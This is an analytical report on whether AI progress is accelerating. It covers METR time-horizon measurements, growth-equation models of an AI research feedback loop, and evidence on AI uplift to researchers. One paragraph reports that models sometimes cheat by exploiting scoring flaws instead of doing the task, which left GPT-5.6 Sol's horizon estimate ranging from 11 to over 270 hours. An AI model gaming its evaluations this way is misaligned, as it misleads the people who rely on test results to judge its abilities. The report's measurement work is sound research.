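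Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend, and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

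An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out in this way. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI would have progressed faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. However, the longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because their times are overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best recent models and make progress look faster than it was.

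### Where the tasks run out

A time horizon is most trustworthy when the test has many tasks shorter and longer than it. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed timed runs of only five. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already called the suite "nearly saturated".

For a model near the end of the list, the horizon depends heavily on how METR draws the curve. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task. When METR corrected the mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The January table predates the correction. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed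 the same, the average doubling time between them would be 130 days instead of 113.

The results for Opus 4.6 show how odd measurements can be near the limit. When METR recalculated the model's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, better than its actual result, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, the horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

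Recalculating the horizons without public tasks nearly removes the fast doubling of early 2026. Most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays where it was, at between 256 and 320 minutes depending on the correction, the implied doubling time from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 rises from about two months to between three and six months.

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with these tasks. The estimate is at least 0.4 doublings beyond Opus 4.6, but because it is only a minimum, it doesn't show when the next doubling happened.

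Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalizes the scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates in June ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts where the model cheated. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at 89 days per doubling, so it is too wide for the model to mark the end of a measured interval.

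METR has since extended the test in a new assessment published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Strictly exponential growth in the time horizon means a constant doubling time, so the finding doesn't support the idea that each doubling is faster than the last. It doesn't rule that idea out either, because people also use "exponential" loosely for any fast growth.

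### Cybersecurity tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, and later estimated 4.7 months.

The later estimate, about 143 days, is close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023. Different testers used different tasks, so METR's choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the fast pace. But the two series test many of the same companies' models on related skills, and METR's own suite includes cybersecurity. The fall from 8 months to 4.7 has the same weakness as METR's three windows, because a single rise in pace is enough to explain it if the later estimate reuses the earlier results.

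### Tasks from real research

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but research work often lacks both. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark horizons therefore greatly exaggerate both how long a task AI can handle and how fast that length is growing.

Naam's evidence comes from inside two AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on its own research tasks, sorted by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI updated its figures in November. From these data, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some of the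 agents' tools failed.

Naam compares these horizons with estimates from benchmarks, using the rule that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as high as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Part of the gap in level arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert in the field could often finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. A horizon 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes would be almost nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. Four hours is still 15 times OpenAI's horizon, and a gap that large is consistent with METR's own findings that AI does worse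 on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

If real horizons were always a thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would double on the same dates, so a gap in level doesn't affect the intervals between doublings. Only Naam's claim about growth is relevant to acceleration, and it depends on the success rate used to define the horizon.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update, make this visible. Agents working without human help improved as follows:

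| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates made by applying METR's formula to the two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

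The faster growth doesn't depend on the formula. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a success rate of around a quarter more than doubled in seven months.

On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. At OpenAI they seem to have grown at different rates, and one possible reason is that success is limited by something that has little to do with task length. If 15% of requests are too vague to complete, for example, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and even large improvements on long tasks will barely raise the 80% horizon. Naam adjusts for such requests and says his conclusions still hold, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

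The mix of tasks may also have changed. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers decide each day what to hand over. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers divided their requests equally between the two, the average would be 52%. If they moved to one monitoring task for every three coding tasks, it would fall to about 39% even if the agents had not changed. Researchers who trust their agents more may well give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. They may also learn which jobs to keep for themselves, which would raise it.

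Four months is also a short period for judging growth. METR's trend is one doubling every 89 to 131 days, which would give only about one doubling between June and October, and single intervals in its series have ranged from 50 to 188 days. Naam therefore has a good case that benchmark horizons overstate how much research AI can do reliably, but a much weaker case that the pace on real work has fallen behind the pace on benchmarks.

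METR's November tests of judgment support the first of these points. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, and that task has no first success from which to start timing.

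## What a feedback loop would do to the intervals

When AI helps with AI research, the intervals between advances tend to get shorter. They also tend to get longer, because new ideas become harder to find. Economists weigh these two effects with an equation from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI, as do several other recent papers:

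dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · L^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and dA/dt is the speed at which that quality rises. *L* is research effort, from people or from AI systems, and the constant *c* sets the overall speed. The meaning of β (beta) and λ (lambda) is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

growth rate of A = c · L^λ / A^β

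β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort improves software only half as fast, in percentage terms, once the software is four times as good. λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 0.65, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.57 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

The milestones in the examples below are doublings of *A*, so each interval is a doubling time.

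### Shrinking intervals without feedback

Suppose that people do all the research and that their effort grows at a steady rate *n*. More effort raises the growth rate of software, and better software lowers it. The two effects cancel when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens at

steady growth rate of A = λn / β

From then on, every doubling takes the same time. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.65, λ/β is 1.3, so if research effort doubles every 7.8 months, software doubles every 6 months.

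But reaching that steady rate takes a while. Suppose that effort used to double every 31 months and software every 24. Then investors get interested in AI, and effort starts to double every 7.8 months. The next six doublings of software take 16.9, 10.9, 8.8, 7.7, 7.1 and 6.8 months. The intervals fall by 60% even though AI does none of the research.

Something similar may have happened at the AI companies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites estimates that staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If staff grew much more slowly before then, the equation would predict a few years of shrinking intervals from hiring alone.

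The percentage by which each interval shrinks gets smaller over time. In this example, the second interval is 35% shorter than the first, but the sixth is only 5% shorter than the fifth. A feedback loop with constant β and λ would shorten every interval by the same percentage. Three or four noisy intervals would not be enough to distinguish the two patterns.

### When AI does all the research

Forethought illustrates full automation with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the intervals are 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, the intervals are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as many papers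 as the last, because twice as many researchers are writing them.

In the equation, full automation means that *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting this gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), and therefore

next doubling time = 2^(β−λ) × last doubling time

The doublings get faster if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this with the *returns parameter*, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The intervals shrink if r is above 1 and lengthen if it is below 1.

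| | β | λ | r | First six doubling times (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, after a rise in hiring | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 16.9, 10.9, 8.8, 7.7, 7.1, 6.8 |
| AI does all the research | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.4 |
| AI does all the research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| AI does all the research | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 4, 4.4, 4.9, 5.5, 6.1, 6.7 |

With r at 1.3, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, so the total time never exceeds about 40 months, however many doublings there are. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. AI does all the research in both cases, but the intervals in the table shrink fastest in the series where AI does none. Shrinking intervals are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feedback loop.

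If each interval were 10% shorter than the last, the Mann-Kendall test would detect the decline only about half the time with eight intervals as noisy as those on the ECI.

Nor does a loop have to accelerate for progress to be fast. When AI takes over the research, the number of researchers could jump from thousands to the equivalent of millions, and the intervals would drop at once. Forethought considers a case in which software doubles in one month at that point and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing all the time, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. (The intervals lengthen by 35% per step here instead of 11% because Forethought leaves out duplicated work, which makes λ equal to 1 and β about 1.43.)

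### Partial automation

Suppose software has been doubling every 6 months when AI doubles the research effort once and then never gets any more helpful. The next doublings take 4.1, 4.5, 4.8, 5.1, 5.4 and 5.5 months. The intervals drop once and then drift back towards 6 months because the faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

For a lasting effect, AI's help has to grow as the software improves. Let each doubling of software multiply research effort by 2^θ (theta), for a given number of people. Full automation in the table above corresponds to θ = 1. The loop can then accelerate without any new staff or chips only if

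θ × r > 1

With r at 1.3, each doubling of software would have to raise research effort by at least 70%.

If the number of researchers keeps growing, a weaker loop still raises the steady pace, to 1/(1 − θr) times what it would be without AI's help. If θr is 0.5, the pace eventually doubles and stays there, so software doubles every 3 months instead of every 6. Intervals that shorten once and then level off are therefore evidence against a self-sustaining loop, but they are also what a weaker loop would produce.

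Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, translate the threshold into ECI points. Taking r to be about 1, they find that each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point since early 2025 has raised it by 9%, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and they think even that is probably too high. The comparison depends heavily on r, and 9% would be enough if r were above about 1.8. The 9% figure is also an average over 16 points, and they expect that recent points added more than earlier ones.

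Tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can raise research output. Suppose AI can do 80% of research tasks and people must do the rest. If research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour raises output only fivefold. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce human work, the limit is higher, about 60-fold with the degree of flexibility that Tadepalli assumes. Either way, the intervals can't keep shrinking unless the human share of the work keeps falling.

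Tadepalli shows that automating more tasks isn't enough either, because a fixed number of AI researchers would have to cover more and more work. AI labour must also become cheaper to run. Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, which must both exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that include values below 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

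The high return to automation, 3.45, depends on what counts as an automated task. Tadepalli infers the spread of automation from METR's 50% time horizon, which doubles every 131 days in the series since 2023. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon seems to take about 19 months to double. At that rate, the return falls to about 0.8, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The 19-month estimate is shaky, but it shows that the result depends heavily on whether researchers can hand over a task that AI completes half the time.

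AI may also speed up only some kinds of improvement. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The first halving of that process's cost reduces the total by 25%, the second reduces the remaining total by 17%, and the third by 10%. The total can never fall below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt", and while it lasted, it would look like the start of a larger one.

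### How much a capability index would show

Most public milestones measure what models can do, which depends on computing power as well as software. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the ECI rises about 4.5 points each time software efficiency or training compute doubles. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, and they cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, although data since 2024 are scarce. These figures imply a rise of about 17 points a year, slightly above the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measured.

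If software progress became twice as fast while computing power kept growing at the same rate, the index would rise by about 24 points a year, only about 40% faster than before. A five-point step would take 76 days instead of 108. The doubling would therefore look much smaller on the index and might take longer to detect.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

The case without feedback offers a way to estimate r before AI takes over the research. At the steady rate, software grows r times as fast as research effort, so

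r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by one of 0.86 to get 1.07. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both software efficiency and research effort triple each year, which makes r equal to 1.

This shortcut works only if growth is already steady. In the hiring example, the first doubling of software takes 16.9 months while effort doubles every 7.8, so dividing the growth rates would suggest an r of 0.46, when the true value is 1.3. Estimates from a period of rapid expansion could therefore be too low, though they could be too high if they miss some of the effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, and a count of staff would not include that work.

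Other estimates come from fitting the growth equation to historical data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI research in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess and other kinds of software.

| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
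|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | – | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, with computing power fixed | AI software as a whole | – | 0.5 to 2 |

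The ranges are not strictly comparable, since Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, the chess and Tadepalli rows have 95% intervals, and Forethought's ranges are judgments. Most central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence inconclusive but advises preparing for an accelerating loop.

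*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why the true value of r could differ from existing estimates. Those estimates mostly measure how much cheaper it has become to train a model of a given quality, whereas the number of automated researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running a finished model. Author counts can be too high or too low, depending on where one draws the boundaries of a field. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after the main training run, so r could be higher. But researchers had more computing power every year, which may account for some of the progress credited to them. If so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

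Even if we knew r exactly, we would know only whether the intervals get shorter or longer. The size of each change depends on the difference between λ and β. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, so r is 1.25. With full automation, each doubling would take only about 5% less time than the last. Chan and colleagues use averages from Ho and Whitfill, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 24% less time. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

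Their value of λ is surprisingly high. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas the usual version of the model assumes that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips could have a million AI researchers waiting for the results of the same few experiments.

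*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a simple way to include this. It splits research effort into cognitive labour *C* and physical inputs *P*, such as equipment:

L = C^γ · P^(1−γ)

The paper sets γ (gamma) at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. If AI labour grows with *A* but the stock of chips stays fixed, the loop accelerates only if 0.7 × r is above 1, which requires an r of at least 1.43. Under these conditions, the loop in the earlier example, where r was 1.3, would not accelerate.

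| Role of computing power, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.65 | First four doubling times (months) |
|---|---|
| Experiments need none | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 |
| It has a 30% weight and stays fixed | 4, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4 |
| It strictly limits research and stays fixed | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 |

AI research may depend on equipment more than other research does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If γ were a third, r would have to exceed 3.

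The formula also assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tests this assumption using data on AI companies. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In an alternative model, which accounts for experiments that need more computing power as the largest models grow, extra labour is almost useless without more chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on wages and on how much computing power went to research.

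So the dispute is largely about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Suppose a company's chips can train ten models as good as GPT-3 at once. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twenty. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that quality, the supply of experiments grows with *A*, and the feedback loop keeps its full strength. But if a useful experiment has to be a tenth the size of the largest training run, the company can run no more experiments than before, because the largest run still uses the same number of chips to produce a better model.

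Forethought expects researchers to find ways around the limit. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, so researchers can learn a good deal about large models from small experiments. They could also design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, or concentrate on prompting and other methods that need few chips.

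However, small experiments can miss ideas that work only at scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Forethought concedes that steady growth in computing power may have given researchers new easy ideas at each scale, in which case they would run out of such ideas if the growth stopped. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods that suit large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. In that case, they might find other methods if they had to.

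A company could test this directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method: asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. Without better data, an r slightly above 1, estimated while computing power was growing, is weak evidence that a loop would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

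### Why the intervals can't shrink to nothing

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 4 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40.5 months. By month 40, software would have doubled 42 times and be about four trillion times as good. Less than a week later, each doubling would take less than a day. Mathematicians call this finite-time divergence, because the curve reaches infinity at a finite time.

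Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation assumes that β and λ never change, but there is a limit to how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software. As AI approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and the intervals would lengthen again. Nobody knows how far away the limit is, so the intervals could shrink for a long time before that happens.

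The time each cycle of the loop takes is a more immediate obstacle. An AI system has to design its successor, which must then be trained and tested before it can take over the research. Training the largest models can take three months or more, but in the series with r at 1.3, the fourth doubling already takes less than three months.

Ord shows that a curve can't reach infinity at a finite date if each round takes at least some minimum time, however large the gain per round. Suppose every round takes three months and successive rounds bring 1, 2, 4 and 8 doublings. The average doubling time in a round falls from three months to about eleven days within a year, but software has doubled only 15 times. For the curve to reach infinity at a finite date, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on add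 up to 4 years, whereas the sum of rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, even though these rounds also approach zero.

If a feedback loop ran in fixed three-month rounds, its milestone dates would be easy to misread. New models would appear no more often than before, but each would pass more milestones at once. Milestones first passed by the same model would have zero time between them, so the list of intervals would show three-month gaps separated by longer and longer runs of zeros. The acceleration would appear in the gain per model rather than in the time between models.

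Forethought replies that training could become faster too. If software made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. This could delay the problem for a long time, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the rounds towards zero.

A hyperbola, one of the curves that Epoch AI fitted to capability data, could therefore fit several years of progress well and still be wrong about what follows. The date at which it reaches infinity is also very sensitive to small errors in λ. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of 4 months, that date is 40 months away if λ is 0.65, 60 months if it is 0.60 and nearly 120 months if it is 0.55. Forecasting models built on these equations are just as sensitive, and the uncertainty in published estimates of r is much larger than the differences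 between these cases.

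## Separating AI's contribution from other causes

AI help with research is only one possible reason for shorter intervals between milestones. Developers may also have found a better training method, bought more computing power, hired more people, gathered more data or trained their models for the tests. These causes affect different fields and companies at different times, so looking at which ones sped up, and when, can help identify the cause.

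### What each cause predicts

| Cause | When the pace rises | Where it rises | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | As companies adopt it | Fields that suit the method, at every company that uses it | Levels off once the method has spread |
| Faster growth in computing power | When the new chips come into use | Most fields, at the companies with the most chips | Falls back when spending grows more slowly |
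| More staff | Gradually, over several years | Most fields, at the companies that hire | Levels off if hiring grows at a steady rate |
| More or better data | When the data goes into training | Fields that the data covers | Depends on the supply of new data |
| Training for the tests | When a test becomes popular | That test and others like it | Ends at saturation |
| Research feedback loop | After AI starts to do a useful share of the research | First at the companies with the best internal models | Keeps rising if the loop is strong enough |

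Which fields speed up is limited evidence of whether AI caused the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think that a loop in which AI improves AI could speed up the narrow ones alone. Such a loop would show up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but so would a training method that relies on checkable answers.

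Comparing companies helps more, because a company's own researchers can use a new model before anyone else. If AI is speeding up its own development, the company with the best internal model should speed up first, while a published method should help everyone who adopts it. But rivals hire each other's staff and copy each other's ideas, so any difference between companies may be short-lived.

### The break of 2024

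The pace of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly doubled in 2024, when AI was probably not yet doing enough research to be the cause. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so it gives figures from inside the company. It reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of just suggesting it. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code.

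Those figures cover one company and one kind of work. Researchers elsewhere may have used AI in ways that don't appear in a count of code, such as generating training data. But AI could have doubled the pace of the whole field in 2024 only if it had also helped a great deal outside programming, the job it was best suited to.

Reasoning models and reinforcement learning fit the evidence better. They arrived at about the time of the speed-up, and Epoch AI notes that developers had explicitly aimed to improve at programming and mathematics, the two main fields covered by the measures that sped up. The pace then stayed roughly level, as one would expect after a one-off change of method. More staff or chips should have helped on WeirdML too, but progress there did not accelerate.

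Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and more computing power per answer arrived together, so it is harder to say which part of the new approach mattered most. Researchers could separate their effects by giving the same model a small and a large computing budget for each question, or by comparing versions with and without the reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can increase its spending on each answer tenfold only as often as customers will pay for it.

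Training compute alone doesn't explain the break well. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth since 2010, which would support a steady pace, though there is too little data since 2024 to rule out a change. Better data may have contributed. Cunningham and colleagues describe filtering the text for the main training run as probably a one-time boost, but companies may be able to keep expanding the data for later stages, perhaps with help from AI.

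None of this shows that AI's contribution stayed small after 2024. If the gains from reasoning models had started to run out in 2025, growing help from AI could have made up the difference and kept the pace level. The release dates would look the same as if reasoning models alone had sustained the pace.

### Revenue that buys chips

Revenue from better models buys more computing power, which helps produce better models. This investment loop is harder to distinguish from a research loop because it can also keep raising the pace of progress.

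By Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but Todd doubts this can last because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a slower typical rate of about threefold a year, and add that companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment. The loop therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as current sales, so it can outpace revenue and can stop abruptly if investors lose confidence.

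Scarce chips weaken the loop. Todd reports that the price of renting compute used to fall by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in the previous four months. If a company's budget doubles while prices rise by 30%, it can buy only about 54% more computing power.

Measuring software efficiency is not enough to separate the two loops. Using more chips for training would raise capability without raising efficiency, but companies also use chips for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% to experiments. Extra chips can therefore speed up software progress even if AI does none of the research. To assign credit, one would need to know how much a company spent on staff, experiments and AI labour each year.

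Todd uses the size of AI's contribution to assess a more recent speed-up. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two. Todd considers four explanations: luck or catching up with rivals, an unusually large training run, general skills that make long tasks much easier, and AI help for Anthropic's researchers. He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Anthropic can't make a jump of that size every two months.

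AI help would have had to make progress about three times as fast to account for Mythos. Todd estimates that it made progress about 1.2 times as fast, based on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, but the company estimated that even this would make overall progress less than twice as fast.

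### Why a faster part makes a slower whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours, so the whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If the extra code in the example added ten hours of review, the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5.

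Under this formula, uplift could also rise quickly later on, because each additional percentage point of the work that AI covers adds more to the overall speed-up than the one before. With *s* fixed at ten, the speed-up is 1.8 when AI covers half the work, 3.6 when it covers 80% and 6.9 when it covers 95%.

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity as a METR researcher, uses Greenblatt's rough formula for the effect on research and development as a whole:

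R&D speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, a researcher who works 1.8 times as fast produces an R&D speed-up of only about 1.4. If software progress speeds up by that amount while training compute keeps growing as before, the effect on the ECI is smaller again:

| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Coding, half of the researcher's work | 10 times |
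| The researcher's work as a whole | 1.8 times |
| Software research and development | 1.4 times |
| Points gained per year on the ECI | About 1.16 times |

In the last row, each doubling of software efficiency or training compute again counts as 4.5 points. A five-point step that used to take 108 days would now take 93. Recent intervals between such steps already vary by about 30%, so the milestone dates could fail to reveal a tenfold speed-up in half of the researchers' work.

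High uplift doesn't show that AI caused a recent rise in pace. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast both last year and this year, it contributed nothing to the change in pace between the two years. An analyst has to measure uplift at least twice to find the AI-attributable speed-up, which is the part of the rise that would vanish if researchers had no AI help.

### Randomised trials

METR tried to measure uplift directly in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

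This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools have improved a lot. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

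A trial can understate AI's effect if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three take one hour each and the other seven take nine, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, as well as trials that give everyone the same tasks. But fixed tasks would leave out one of AI's main effects, which is to change what people choose to work on.

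### Asking the researchers

Surveys avoid this selection problem, but they depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. The developers in the first trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points, which was enough to reverse the sign of the effect.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the speed-up may do little for the project because the researcher would have skipped the dashboard without AI.

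Even the figures for value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also unrepresentative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

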